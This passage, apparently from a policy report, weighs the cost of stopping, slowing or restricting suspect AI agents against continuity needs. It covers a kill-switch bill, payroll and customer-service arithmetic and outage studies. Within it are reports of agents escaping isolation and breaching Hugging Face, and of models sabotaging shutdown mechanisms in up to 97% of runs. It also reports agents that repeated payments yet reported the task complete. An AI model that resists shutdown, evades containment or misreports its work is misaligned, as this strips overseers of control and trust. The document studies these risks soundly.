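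Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. The definition includes unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. It also includes interference with a lawful shutdown, concealment from monitoring, and the pursuit of a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended. Incidents during structured testing do not count, which may exclude the event that prompted the bill. In that event, an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside a test.

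A developer that defied an emergency order would risk a penalty of up to $20 million a day. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to respond, but the order would stay in force throughout. Customers could therefore lose the model for a week before the first appeal was decided. For a company that pays its staff every second Friday, a week-long outage has an even chance of including a payday. Under the bill, customers could not appeal themselves. The developer would have to notify them as soon as practicable, but only after it received the order.

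The bill does make some allowance for dependence. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as milder measures such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving dependent work to "a backup system or an earlier version". But the Secretary could decide against requiring any of these measures, so a business could not be sure that its supplier would have an earlier version ready.

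Gartner's *First Take* (2026) advises companies to prepare for such an order now. An agent hard-coded to use one developer's model will break as soon as that model goes offline, and strict limits on the model's use could also halt the process. Gartner recommends that companies put their own software between the agent and the model so they can redirect requests to another developer's model or to an open-source one on their own servers. It also expects clients and insurers to start asking what happens if the model disappears. Gartner describes disruptions to outside models as highly probable but gives no figure, and it sells advice on how to avoid them.

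The US government has already forced a shutdown without the bill. In June 2026 it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) called the order an awkward use of the law and presented the bill as a remedy.

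In a case like this, a customer's stopping threshold is irrelevant. The sudden stop disrupts the customer's business whether or not the customer distrusts the agent, and the customer can only influence how severe the disruption is.

### What the ISACA poll measured

Few organisations seem to have prepared in the way the continuity view recommends. The best-known figures come from ISACA (2026), a professional association for people who audit, secure and govern computer systems. Between 6 and 22 February 2026, it asked 681 such professionals in Europe how long their organisation would need to stop an AI system after a security incident. Of these, 59% did not know and 21% said within half an hour.

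The worldwide results were similar. Among more than 3,400 respondents, ISACA (2026) found that 56% did not know how quickly they could halt a system, 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes and 7% said it would take longer. Of those who gave a time, about four in five said 60 minutes or less.

ISACA's suggestion that a compromised system could run unchecked for more than half an hour at most organisations doesn't follow from the European figures. A privacy officer may not know how long a shutdown takes, even if an engineer at the same organisation could do it in a minute. The poll also asked about AI systems in general, which could mean anything from a writing assistant to an agent that sends payments.

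ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports that only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that another 39% did not know whether one existed. An organisation may have a procedure that its auditors and security staff have never heard of, even though they are among the people who would need it in an emergency. In both the European and the worldwide polls, 20% did not know who would be accountable if an AI system caused harm, so some organisations may also lack the named owner that an inventory should provide.

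None of these answers measures willingness to stop an agent. ISACA asked how fast an organisation *could* halt a system in a security incident, so respondents did not have to decide whether the evidence justified a shutdown. The question also did not mention what else would stop with the system. The payroll manager could truthfully answer "within a minute" and still leave her agent running until Friday. Someone else might be ready to order a shutdown without knowing how long it would take.

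A poll about willingness to cut off an agent would need to describe both the suspected problem and the consequences of stopping the agent. A pollster might ask whether respondents would stop a payroll agent two days before payday if there were a 20% chance that someone had tampered with it. The pollster could then vary the chance, or offer a working fallback, and see how many respondents changed their minds. If a fallback made little difference, that would be evidence against the continuity view.

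### Untested plans, idle models and shared faults

Critics of exit plans complain that companies write them for regulators and never try them. This complaint has some support even in finance, where the rules are strictest. *Building resilient third-party exit strategies*, an article published by the trade body UK Finance but giving its authors' own views, reports that many firms struggle to show they could keep important services running within acceptable limits during a stressed exit. It says that firms often don't understand well how their own systems connect, that suppliers are reluctant to share technical details, and that tests too rarely cover a supplier's failure. It gives no figures for any of this.

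Supporters of preparation can reply that regulators can require tests. According to the same article, some firms cannot outsource work until they have shown that they have exit plans and have tested them. The rules for companies that issue website security certificates also became stricter after 2024. Outside such industries, though, a company that skips its tests may face no consequences until it needs to stop an agent.

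Even a conscientious company cannot test everything, because a full rehearsal could cause the disruption it wants to avoid, but it can learn a good deal from smaller tests. The payroll team could calculate last month's wages without the agent and check them against the agent's figures to the penny, without paying anyone. A customer-service department could send one conversation in twenty to the fallback, and software engineers could make one release a month by hand. These tests would show whether the fallback works, but not whether it can handle the full load, since three clerks who can pay 150 people by hand in a day may be unable to pay 3,000.

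Cost is a more serious objection, since the company pays for a second model it may never use. Suppose that model costs $120,000 a year, including the engineers' time. In the running example, an owner with a 20% suspicion expects to lose $1.4 million without a fallback and $200,000 with one. The second model therefore saves an expected $1.2 million each time such a suspicion arises, and pays for itself if that happens at least once every ten years.

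That seems a reasonable price for a payroll of 3,000, especially as the fallback would also help during ordinary outages. The same expense would be hard to justify for an agent that summarises meetings. DORA allows such judgements, since it requires financial companies to weigh the costs and benefits of using different suppliers but not to hire a second one. A manual procedure costs much less than a standby model, although the company has to keep people who can carry it out.

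A fallback is worth less if the fault that stops the first agent can also stop the second. If there is a 50% chance that both models fail together, the expected stopping cost is halfway between $200,000 and $2 million, or $1.1 million, and the threshold rises from 3% to about 16%. This is an obvious risk with two models from one supplier, because they may share training data, security weaknesses and data centres, and the supplier's bankruptcy would remove both. The Pentagon has moved to using several models, and a business that wants the same protection would need a second supplier.

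The value of a second supplier depends on why the agent has to stop. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its other models remained available, so a customer with one of those in reserve could have kept working. If an order had applied to the whole company, that customer would have needed a second supplier.

In the payroll case, the fault may lie outside the model, in a tool that an attacker has taken over or a clerk's spreadsheet that contains the wrong bank details. A second model from another supplier would then receive the same false information. The manager would do better to use last payday's file and have a clerk telephone the eleven employees.

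## The view that slow or partial withdrawal is often safer

The payroll manager may be right to hesitate, although pessimists and continuity planners both treat her hesitation as a problem. Stopping a system abruptly can cause a second incident, sometimes worse than the first. An owner who withdraws an agent slowly, or removes only some of its powers, may therefore do less harm overall.

### How a stop can cause a second incident

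A refinery holds material under heat and pressure, which the running process keeps under control. An operator who cuts the power can cause the very explosion they meant to prevent. Perez describes how safety law adapted to this risk. US rules leave emergency shutdown to qualified operators following written procedures. Even when a court halts work because of an imminent danger, the law allows the work to end "in a safe and orderly manner". Machinery standards likewise distinguish cutting the power at once from a controlled stop, in which the machine comes to rest before the power is cut.

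Stopping a machine can also remove something that nobody realised it was providing. In July 2013 a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil was parked for the night on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. It was held in place by hand brakes and air brakes, and the air brakes needed a running locomotive to keep up their pressure. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. The air brakes slowly lost pressure, the train rolled into the town, and the derailment and fire killed 47 people. An AI agent can also take on an unnoticed second job, as when a payroll agent becomes the only working link to the accounting system.

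But Lac-Mégantic is poor evidence for leaving a suspect machine running, since the firefighters could hardly have let the locomotive burn. The engineer had set too few hand brakes, and regulators responded with rules on securing parked trains. Those rules are closer to the continuity planners' advice than to an argument for delaying a shutdown.

The argument is stronger where other people need the service from minute to minute. Suppose a hospital's agent passes drug orders from doctors to the pharmacy. If it stopped overnight, some patients would miss their medicine, and others might be given it twice as nurses phoned the orders through. A bank that stopped using an agent to screen card payments for fraud would have to refuse every payment or approve them all unchecked. If a payments network did the same, thousands of shops would face that choice at once. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that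 the usual argument for an off switch assumes that using it creates no greater hazard. They think this can be true, particularly for systems with clear boundaries and well-tested procedures for intervening.

### Stopping an agent halfway through a payment run

Suppose that when the pay run stops after 1,400 of 3,000 payments, the agent has also asked the bank to make payment 1,401 but has not received a reply. The bank may never have received the request, it may have paid but its confirmation may have been lost, or the request may still be in a queue. The payroll system's records look the same in all three cases.

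Wrongly guessing whether an action went through can cost money. In a test in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), an agent had to send $200 to each of eight coworkers, and its first payment went through but returned an error. In one run, the agent checked its past payments and went on to the other seven people. In another, it started again and paid the first coworker twice. This emptied the account, so the agent charged the last payment to the user's card.

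Checking whether an interrupted action went through before repeating it does not always prevent duplicates. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) gave nine models tasks involving simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment, and interrupted their requests. When an action had gone through and only the reply was missing, the stronger models almost always checked, and repeated the action in 0.5% of cases. When the request was still on its way, the check found nothing and they repeated the action in 56% of cases. Agents that had duplicated something reported the task as complete 90% of the time.

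A clerk who took over from a stopped agent would also see no record of payment 1,401 and might send it again. She could wait before resending it, but she would need to know how long a request can stay in the queue. When Li delayed requests by up to two hours, waiting an hour before checking still left duplicates in 16% of cases.

A better remedy is an idempotency key, a unique reference attached to each payment so that the bank makes it only once, however many times the request arrives. When Li made every service accept these keys, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred because an agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed it on the second. The clerk would therefore need the agent's original key, which she could lose if stopping the agent wiped its memory. Such keys have long been used in computing, but agent software has not adopted them systematically,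 according to *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026).

Keys also don't show who has been paid. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) crashed an agent's software at chosen moments or sent it the same request twice. Simple set-ups repeated the action in 117 of 200 cases. A fuller set-up, with keys, a log of intended actions and a routine that checked afterwards what had happened, repeated none. With only the checking routine switched off, there were still no duplicates, but after all 100 crashes that came just after an action, the software could not determine whether the action had taken place. The full protections made the software about seven times slower. That could matter a great deal to a card network but would hardly matter to a payroll, since 3,000 payments would take 17 minutes even at three actions a second, the slower of Xu's two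 test speeds.

A stopped agent can also leave records locked. Payroll software may mark a pay run as in progress so that two people cannot change it at once. If the mark remains after the agent stops, a clerk cannot open the run to finish it. Strict checks can make this worse. Xu's full set-up did not mark an action as finished without saved evidence, and when Xu made the saving fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved.

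Meanwhile, other agents are waiting for the payroll agent's output. The budgeting agent may wait indefinitely, or it may mistake the 1,400 payments for the whole payroll and report less than half of the real wage bill.

The manager can avoid most of this by stopping the agent between payments. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) describes a shutdown that first removes the agent's power to start or delegate new work. The system then counts as "draining" until every part has provided proof that it has stopped, and acknowledging the order is not proof. Perez points out that the EU's AI Act calls for a halt in a safe state but doesn't define one. For a payroll, a safe state could mean that the bank has confirmed what happened to payment 1,401, the agent does not start payment 1,402, and someone has a saved list of everyone paid.

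Draining takes minutes, or perhaps hours if the bank is slow to answer, so it cannot justify keeping a suspect agent for the 14 days of a planned withdrawal. The reason for waiting that long is that the business needs the agent's work, and an owner who accepts this reason can still reduce the agent's powers in the meantime.

### Restrictions short of a stop

O'Brien and colleagues list ways a developer can restrict a model without withdrawing it. The developer can limit who uses the model, how fast it works, which tools it can reach and how much it does on its own, and can ban it from high-stakes uses. A business can restrict its own agent in similar ways, as in these examples for the payroll, customer and software agents.

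| Limit on | Payroll agent | Customer agent | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Takes instructions only from the payroll manager | Answers only customers who have logged in | Takes jobs only from the release team |
| Rate | Pays at most 200 people an hour | Issues at most 20 refunds an hour | Makes at most one release a day |
| Tools | Cannot edit bank details | Can look up orders but not issue refunds | Can use test systems but not live ones |
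| Autonomy | Prepares a payment file for a clerk to submit | Drafts replies for staff to send | Waits for an engineer to approve each release |
| High-stakes uses | Leaves large one-off payments to a clerk | Passes safety complaints to staff | Leaves login and payment code to engineers |

Limits are more useful for some jobs than others. If the average refund is $50, a limit of 20 an hour keeps the customer agent's losses from refunds to about $1,000 an hour, and most customers would not notice the limit. A limit of 200 wage payments an hour would stretch the pay run to 15 hours and still let all the money go out. Taking away the software agent's access to live systems removes most of the danger but also halts releases, although the agent can keep running tests.

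For the payroll manager, the best restriction is probably to let the agent calculate the wages but have a clerk compare its payment file with last payday's before sending it to the bank. Comparing 3,000 account numbers in a spreadsheet takes a few minutes. Wages would go to the same accounts as last time, except for new starters and changes that the clerk had confirmed by telephone. The agent could still do damage by tampering with the amounts, so the clerk would also need to look for unusual totals.

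*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, November 2026) advises policymakers to look for the least disruptive measure that will halt the incident. Two hypothetical cases from O'Brien and colleagues illustrate when a partial measure is enough. In one, criminals and political groups misuse a model on a large scale. The developer restores an hourly limit on use but exempts approved customers such as emergency services. In the other, attackers are getting dangerous biological information past a model's filters. The developer considers keeping approved customers connected, but withdraws the model from everyone because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

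Companies and regulators already restrict systems instead of stopping them. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. According to Perez, OpenAI paused any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules and confined the model to isolated test systems, but continued developing it. The US road safety regulator's 2023 recall of two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature left every car on the road and used a software update to add driver alerts and restrictions. These cases show that restriction is practical, but we cannot compare their results with what would have happened after a full stop.

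### A calculation with three options

In the earlier example, stopping at once costs $2 million and misbehaviour throughout a 14-day withdrawal would cost $7 million. Suppose the company can also restrict the agent for those 14 days. This costs $0.3 million in staff time and delays, and leaves half the harm, or $3.5 million. If p is the probability that the agent is misbehaving, the expected costs in millions of dollars are

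continue: 7p

restrict: 0.3 + 3.5p

stop: 2

Continuing is cheaper than restricting when 7p < 0.3 + 3.5p, which means p < 0.3 / 3.5, or about 9%. Restricting is cheaper than stopping when 0.3 + 3.5p < 2, which means p < 1.7 / 3.5, or about 49%.

| Probability of misbehaviour | Continue | Restrict | Stop | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.35 million | $0.475 million | $2 million | Continue |
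| 20% | $1.4 million | $1 million | $2 million | Restrict |
| 40% | $2.8 million | $1.7 million | $2 million | Restrict |
| 60% | $4.2 million | $2.4 million | $2 million | Stop |

The restriction gives the owner a reason to act from 9%, which will appeal to anyone who wants suspect agents dealt with early. But it also raises the threshold for stopping the agent from 29% to 49%, and people who want suspect agents turned off will dislike that.

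Restricting is worthwhile only if it costs little enough compared with stopping. At the old threshold of 29%, continuing and stopping both cost $2 million. Restricting costs $0.3 million plus half of the $2 million cost of continuing, or $1.3 million, so it is the cheapest option. In general, a restriction that removes a share f of the harm can be the cheapest option only if it costs less than f × C, where C is the stopping cost. Here the limit is $1 million. A good fallback makes restricting less useful. If it cut the stopping cost to $200,000, the limit would fall to $100,000, and the $0.3 million restriction would never be the cheapest option.

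### Objections to going slowly

The calculation leaves out the possibility that a restricted agent will find a way around the restriction. Perez warns that if an agent loses access to one tool, its software may retry, switch to another tool or send the task through a different channel. In the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, some 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages and got onto the internet. A human thief can adapt too, for instance by inflating a fake employee's wages when changes to bank details no longer work. In the example, a restriction that leaves more than 85% of the harm is not the cheapest option at any probability.

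It is hard to say how often agents would resist being shut down. In one set of experiments that Perez reviews, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, even when told to allow the shutdown. Most were more likely to resist when that instruction was in their standing orders than when it was in the user's message. But in a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations, agents resisted shutdown at a rate of about 16%, which was among the lowest for the kinds of misbehaviour it measured. Withdrawing an agent's keys is a more reliable way to enforce a restriction than giving it an instruction, which it may disregard.

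A second objection is that temporary exceptions tend to last. If the restricted agent causes no trouble for two weeks, finishing the withdrawal will seem less urgent. Suppose the restriction lasts 28 days instead of 14. It then costs $0.6 million, and the harm again comes to $7 million, because the daily harm is halved but continues for twice as long. The expected cost is 0.6 + 7p million dollars, which for any value of p is more than the cost of leaving the agent at full power for 14 days and then removing it on schedule.

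One remedy is to make permission lapse unless somebody renews it. Perez discusses proposals for AI chips that would stop working without regularly renewed authorisation, and also recommends that emergency orders to stop an AI system expire unless the authority shows again that they are necessary. A company could give a restricted agent keys that expire after 14 days, so that the agent stops if nobody acts. However, a manager asked to renew the keys two days before payday would be under the same pressure as before.

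Leniency can also reward companies that failed to prepare. The company with a good fallback should stop its agent at a probability of 3%, while its unprepared competitor can justify running an equally dangerous agent, under restrictions, at 48%. Browser makers have complained similarly about certificate companies that gave customers extra time to replace faulty website certificates. A regulator that considers how much damage a stop would do will be most lenient with the businesses that did least to reduce that damage. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, and the AI Kill Switch Act contains a similar provision.

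Patients suffer when a hospital's systems stop, no matter who neglected the backup, so ignoring the harm of a sudden cutoff would punish the wrong people. Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities have a legal duty to keep a minimum service going when their AI is interrupted, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain the water supply. A regulator could then allow a slow withdrawal and still fine the organisation for being unable to provide that service without the AI.

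### Where the three views disagree

All three views are compatible with the same arithmetic. They differ over three questions of fact.

The first is how much a sudden stop disrupts the business. Pessimists expect the disruption to grow as agents take on more work, while continuity planners expect rehearsal to keep it low. The case for going slowly holds only if a sudden stop causes a lot of disruption and a restriction causes little. That may be true when an agent handles wages, but not when it handles software releases.

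The case for slow withdrawal also depends on whether people or a second model can take over the agent's work. If clerks can still run the payroll, or another model can do so within hours, a company has little reason to keep a suspect agent for two weeks. Where neither can, many exit plans will fail when companies need them.

When an organisation is told to stop using an agent, a slow withdrawal is safer only if the organisation uses the extra time to move the work elsewhere. If it spends that time asking for more time, critics are right to treat a request for delay as an early form of refusal.

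## What a sudden stop costs in payroll, customer service and software deployment

How much a sudden stop disrupts a business depends on what the agent does and when it stops. The disruption differs between the company's payroll, customer service and software deployment agents, and for payroll it also changes from day to day.

### Payroll

The payroll manager could stop her agent at little cost on the day after payday. Suppose her clerks need four working days to prepare a pay run without it, so they must start on Monday morning for a Friday payday. Until then, stopping the agent costs only their overtime, perhaps $15,000. By Wednesday they cannot finish in time, and the cost rises to the $150,000 in emergency payments and extra work from the earlier example. If the agent could misdirect $600,000, the stopping threshold is 2.5% on Monday morning and 25% on Wednesday, even though the evidence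 against the agent is the same.

A thief cannot collect any wages before payday, so the manager would have time to investigate during the quiet week, although a suspect agent could still alter or leak records. Her real deadline was Monday morning, but she didn't discover the changed bank details until Wednesday. If the company checked all such changes a week before payday and held any later ones for the next payroll run, she would learn of the problem while she could still stop the agent with little disruption.

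Thousands of employers lost part of their payroll system in December 2021. On Saturday 11 December the software company UKG discovered a ransomware attack on its Kronos Private Cloud, which employers used to record hours and prepare pay. Ransomware locks a victim's systems until the victim pays. Two days later UKG warned customers that repairs might take several weeks and advised them to make other arrangements, according to H-ISAC (2021), a group through which health organisations share security warnings. Sullivan (2022), in *Hackers disrupt payroll for thousands of employers*, put the number of affected employees at about eight million. On 22 January, six weeks after the attack, UKG said it had restored the core services to every customer, according to SHRM's *Concerns Linger Following UKG Ransomware Attack*.

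UMass Memorial Health, a hospital group in Massachusetts, learned of the outage on the Sunday and had four days to find a way to pay more than 16,000 people. Its finance chief told HR Dive that the group copied its last complete payroll and adjusted it for staff who had joined or left. This was nearly the same workaround as sending the bank last payday's file, and staff were paid on the normal day.

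But the errors accumulated as the outage went on. The copied payroll did not reflect overtime, shift bonuses or holiday work, and some salaried staff were underpaid because they had worked only part of the week that UMass copied. By 4 January, after three weekly paydays, a union said staff had reported over 11,000 paycheck errors. If each error affected a different payment, that is nearly a quarter of the roughly 48,000 payments made by then, and the union represented only some of the employees. UMass ran its first clean payroll on 3 February, almost eight weeks after the attack.

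Other employers also improvised. Sullivan reports that Santa Fe had most of its 1,500 city employees record their hours in spreadsheets, while Cleveland estimated hours for 8,000 people and set up a "war room" of administrators to reconcile their pay. A hospital cafeteria worker in Pittsburgh was missing about 54 hours of pay. According to his lawsuit, supervisors told him 2,000 others had the same problem.

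Some of the cost came later, through the courts. PepsiCo agreed to pay about $23.9 million in wages it was believed to owe, plus $12.75 million, according to *PepsiCo Failed to Track Workers’ Hours Following Kronos Ransomware Attack*. The settlement covered 17 weekly pay periods, the last of which ended eleven weeks after UKG restored its core services. Only the $12.75 million counts as a cost of the stoppage, since PepsiCo would have owed the wages anyway. That figure excludes the time PepsiCo's staff spent on corrections. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the food company Cargill settled a similar case for $2.4 million.

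An employer that stops its own agent should be better off than these companies in one respect, because it would normally still have the timesheets. UKG's customers waited ten days even for a spreadsheet of the hours already recorded, according to The Stack. However, UMass still had the software and staff to send payments once it had decided on the amounts, and a company that had handed those steps to an agent might not. The experience suggests that copying an old payroll works well for one payday but poorly for six, and that correcting pay can take much longer than restoring the system, as Canada's government also found with its Phoenix payroll.

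UMass's finance chief called the outage the most serious problem the organisation had ever faced, yet UMass stayed with Kronos. He said "we have to be" a customer because replacing the system would take two years. UMass planned to use the timekeeping part of another system as a backup, but that was also two years away. The pessimists' prediction that a business will keep a system after a serious failure held in this case, although UMass had reason to doubt the supplier's security, not to suspect that the software was acting against it.

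### Customer service

Customer service has no gap between paydays when a company could stop its agent with less disruption. Suppose 100 customers an hour contact the company and, with the agent stopped, the remaining staff can answer only 20. The queue then grows by 80 people an hour. Once the agent or a replacement starts work, it and the staff can together answer 150 people an hour, so with 100 new customers still arriving each hour, the queue shrinks by 50 an hour.

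| Length of stop | Customers waiting at the end | Time to clear the queue | Total time customers spend waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80 | 1.6 hours | 104 hours |
| 4 hours | 320 | 6.4 hours | 1,664 hours |
| 8 hours | 640 | 12.8 hours | 6,656 hours |

An eight-hour stop lasts twice as long as a four-hour stop but causes four times as much waiting, because more people wait and each of them waits longer. If waiting is what costs the company money, the stopping cost is a × T², where T is the time until a replacement works and a is a constant. With misbehaviour costing h an hour, the stopping threshold is then

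p > (a × T²) / (h × T) = (a × T) / h

Suppose that every hour a customer waits costs the company $2 in lost sales, and a misbehaving agent does $5,000 of harm an hour. If a replacement takes eight hours, stopping the agent at once costs about $13,300, while eight hours of misbehaviour would cost $40,000, so the threshold is 33%. If the replacement takes four hours, the threshold is 17%. A faster replacement lowers the threshold here, unlike in the earlier calculation, where each day without the agent costs the same amount. A standby that works within an hour is therefore especially valuable in customer service.

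Real queues do not grow like this for long, because people give up. That limits the waiting, but the company loses some of their business, and those who try again by telephone or email add to the load. After an outage the old agent eventually comes back, but if a company cuts off its agent for good and has no replacement, 80 more customers an hour go unanswered until it finds more staff or reduces the number of calls.

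Stopping a customer service agent at three in the morning leaves fewer customers waiting, but it may not change the decision much, because an agent that talks to fewer customers also has fewer chances to leak their data or issue false refunds. It is better to stop it when there are the most staff on duty per customer, which might be a weekday morning.

Evidence on customer service during AI outages mostly concerns software that helps human staff. As Wu (2026) recounts in *AIDA*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) found that support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down, apparently because they had learned from it. This is encouraging for companies whose agents draft replies that staff edit and send, but it offers little reassurance where the agent answers customers alone, because staff there have had no practice.

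### Software deployment

Many software teams test and release their programs through GitHub Actions, a service that runs these steps automatically whenever someone changes the code. On 6 August 2026, it had an outage that lasted 10 hours and 42 minutes. According to GitHub (2026), a routine update briefly reduced the service's capacity, the remaining servers became overloaded, and the failures spread. IncidentHub's *The August 6, 2026 GitHub Actions Outage* (2026) reports that at the outage's peak, 71% of runs hit failures in GitHub's infrastructure and three quarters of the others were more than five minutes late. Two companies, commercetools and WordPress VIP, reported problems releasing software to their customers.

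The overloaded services recovered after about two hours. Most of the remaining time was spent clearing the backlog, partly because a bug kept machines retrying jobs that were no longer valid. GitHub could not replay some of the lost requests, so customers had to restart those runs by hand. Stopping a release agent would probably cause similar problems. Work would pile up while the agent was off, and someone would have to find and restart some of it.

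GitHub published no estimate of what its customers lost. Most probably lost little, since a feature released a day late is worth almost as much. They also had practice in dealing with outages. IncidentHub counted 48 Actions outages between 1 January and 7 August 2026, or about one every four and a half days.

A late security fix can be far more expensive. If a company needs to release an urgent fix six times a year, at unpredictable times, the chance of needing one is about 0.5% during an eight-hour stop and about 21% during a 14-day stop. A short stop therefore carries little risk unless a fix is already waiting, which the engineer who stops the agent can check in a minute. Stopping the agent for longer is safe only if someone can still release a fix by hand.

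Leaving a suspect release agent running can do much more harm than stopping it, because the agent could put malicious code into software that every customer installs. Stopping it does little harm, so the case for slow withdrawal is weakest here. The owner should stop the agent on quite weak evidence and investigate afterwards.

GitHub also showed by accident what withdrawing one credential can do. On 26 May 2026, its automated account review wrongly suspended the account that GitHub Actions uses to identify itself, according to GitHub's *Incident with Actions and Pages* (2026). No new run could start for 96 minutes, and some runs kept failing for another 40. The incident disrupted GitHub's own coding agent, among other products. GitHub restored the account and four minutes later exempted it from further automated review. The exemption was a sensible response to a false alarm, but it also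 removed a check on a powerful account, presumably because so much depended on it.

### When programmers suddenly lost AI tools

Researchers have studied several cases in which programmers lost an AI tool without warning. The first was in Italy, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 over privacy concerns. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France before and after the block. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new version of a program on a given day fell by about half for two business days, down 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4%. Over the next three business days, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

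Kreitmeir and Raschky describe the result as a 50% fall in output, which is too strong. Their broader measures of activity, such as the number of changes to code, did not fall significantly, and neither did releases by unaffiliated users. They also found that Italians quickly turned to tools to get around internet blocks, and suggest that the time this took explains the dip.

Their larger follow-up, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covered 36,000 users. It found no overall change for experienced developers, though simple tasks such as debugging slowed slightly, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). Less experienced developers produced more and better work without ChatGPT. But the ban left GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, available, so many of these developers still had an AI tool. Early 2023 models also did far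 less of a programmer's work than today's agents do.

Wu studied more recent and more frequent interruptions, using a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 AI and computing providers between January 2025 and October 2026. Of these, 709 interrupted the model companies' developer services for between an hour and a day, averaging 3.6 hours. Wu compared the timing of outages with records from Ethereum, a public blockchain where anyone can see when traders release new trading programs and when existing programs trade.

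Wu estimates that on the day of an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, a third fewer accounts than usual released a new trading program. The number was down by a third again two days later, then rose to 23% above normal the next day, although that rebound could be chance. Over the four days, about 15% fewer accounts released programs, with a margin of error from almost no loss to 31%. The same traders did not release significantly fewer programs of other kinds, which makes it more likely that the outages caused the drop. But the blockchain does not record who used AI, so Wu infers the traders' dependence on it from the timing.

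Trading programs already in use mostly kept running during outages. The number of arbitrage trades, which exploit price differences between markets, stayed within about 4% of normal. Forced sales of borrowers' collateral were much less frequent, and Wu could not establish why. The programs could continue because they act in milliseconds, too fast to consult a language model. A payroll agent that calls a model at every step would stop at once. A company could avoid this by having AI write an ordinary payroll program, which would keep paying people if the AI became unavailable. The company would then need the AI only when the tax rules changed.

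The US government's suspension of Fable 5, from 12 June to 1 July 2026, lasted much longer than these outages. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 programmers who had used the model during the three days it was available and compared them with 8,908 who used Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 throughout. The Fable 5 users switched within a day. The share of their proposed code changes that named Fable 5 fell from 82% to under 1%, and three quarters named Opus 4.8 instead.

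The switch had little visible effect on their work. The share of changes that went into a project within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5 (margin of error −1.4 to +4.3 points). The programmers proposed 5.0 changes a day during the suspension and 4.8 before the model's release. Almost all changes were already accepted before Fable 5 appeared, usually by the people who had written them, so the measure could hardly have detected better code. Hua also left out the weekend after the order, when any confusion would have been greatest, and three days is too short a time to become very dependent on a model.

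These studies suggest that a programmer who loses an AI tool recovers within about three days, and sooner if a similar model is available. The programmers could still do the work themselves, so the results are a poor guide to losing an agent that works alone. If recovery did take three days, software releases would be slightly late. Customer service, with 80 people an hour going unanswered, would have 5,760 customers waiting or lost. The payroll manager, starting on Wednesday, would miss payday.

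### What "cost per hour of downtime" figures measure

Companies can use published averages to make a quick estimate of what a sudden stop would cost. The best known come from Splunk, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, and the research firm Oxford Economics. Frontier Enterprise's *Downtime takes US$600B toll on Global 2000 firms* describes their 2026 survey of 2,000 executives at companies in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. They put the total cost of unplanned downtime at $600 billion a year, or an average of $300 million per company. TechRadar's *'Downtime is inevitable; prolonged disruption is not'* gives the figure as $15,000 a minute, or $900,000 an hour.

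These sums rest on executives' answers, and they include costs that a company would not incur by stopping its own agent. Splunk's *The Hidden Costs of Downtime* (2026) puts regulatory fines at $51 million and ransomware payments at $40 million, alongside $95 million in lost revenue. Oxford Economics' *The Hidden Costs of Downtime 2026* (2026) describes the survey as a study of downtime caused by cybersecurity incidents, which tend to be worse than a planned switch-off. The definition of downtime is also broad. In the previous edition, it meant "any service degradation or outage", according to Splunk's *Uncovering Downtime’s $400B Impact*, so a slow website would count as well as a complete shutdown.

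PepsiCo is large enough to be in the Global 2000, so its experience with Kronos gives a rough check on the average of $15,000 a minute. At that rate, six weeks would cost about $907 million. PepsiCo's settlement was under $37 million, and most of that was wages it owed anyway. Staff time and other expenses would add to this, but probably not hundreds of millions. The average is far too high here because it includes failures that halt a company's sales, which the Kronos failure did not do.

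A single average rate also treats every minute as equally costly. It would overstate the cost of stopping a payroll agent just after payday. For a customer service agent, it would overstate the cost of the first hour and understate that of the eighth. Someone who wanted to keep a suspect agent running could use the average to make almost any stop look unaffordable. At $15,000 a minute, stopping the payroll agent for the five quietest days of the cycle would appear to cost $108 million, even though the company's entire pay run is $6 million.

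A company can get better figures from its own brief outages and rehearsals by recording what went wrong after an hour, a day and a week. It would need at least two estimates for the payroll agent, one for a stop on the day after payday and one for a stop on the Wednesday before payday.

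## Whether people can take the work back

A company can take work back from an agent only if it has enough people with the necessary skills and working access to the tools and records. The programmers who lost their AI tools had all of this, but a company that cuts off an agent may not. For example, a full team of expert clerks cannot make payments if only the agent can submit the payment file.

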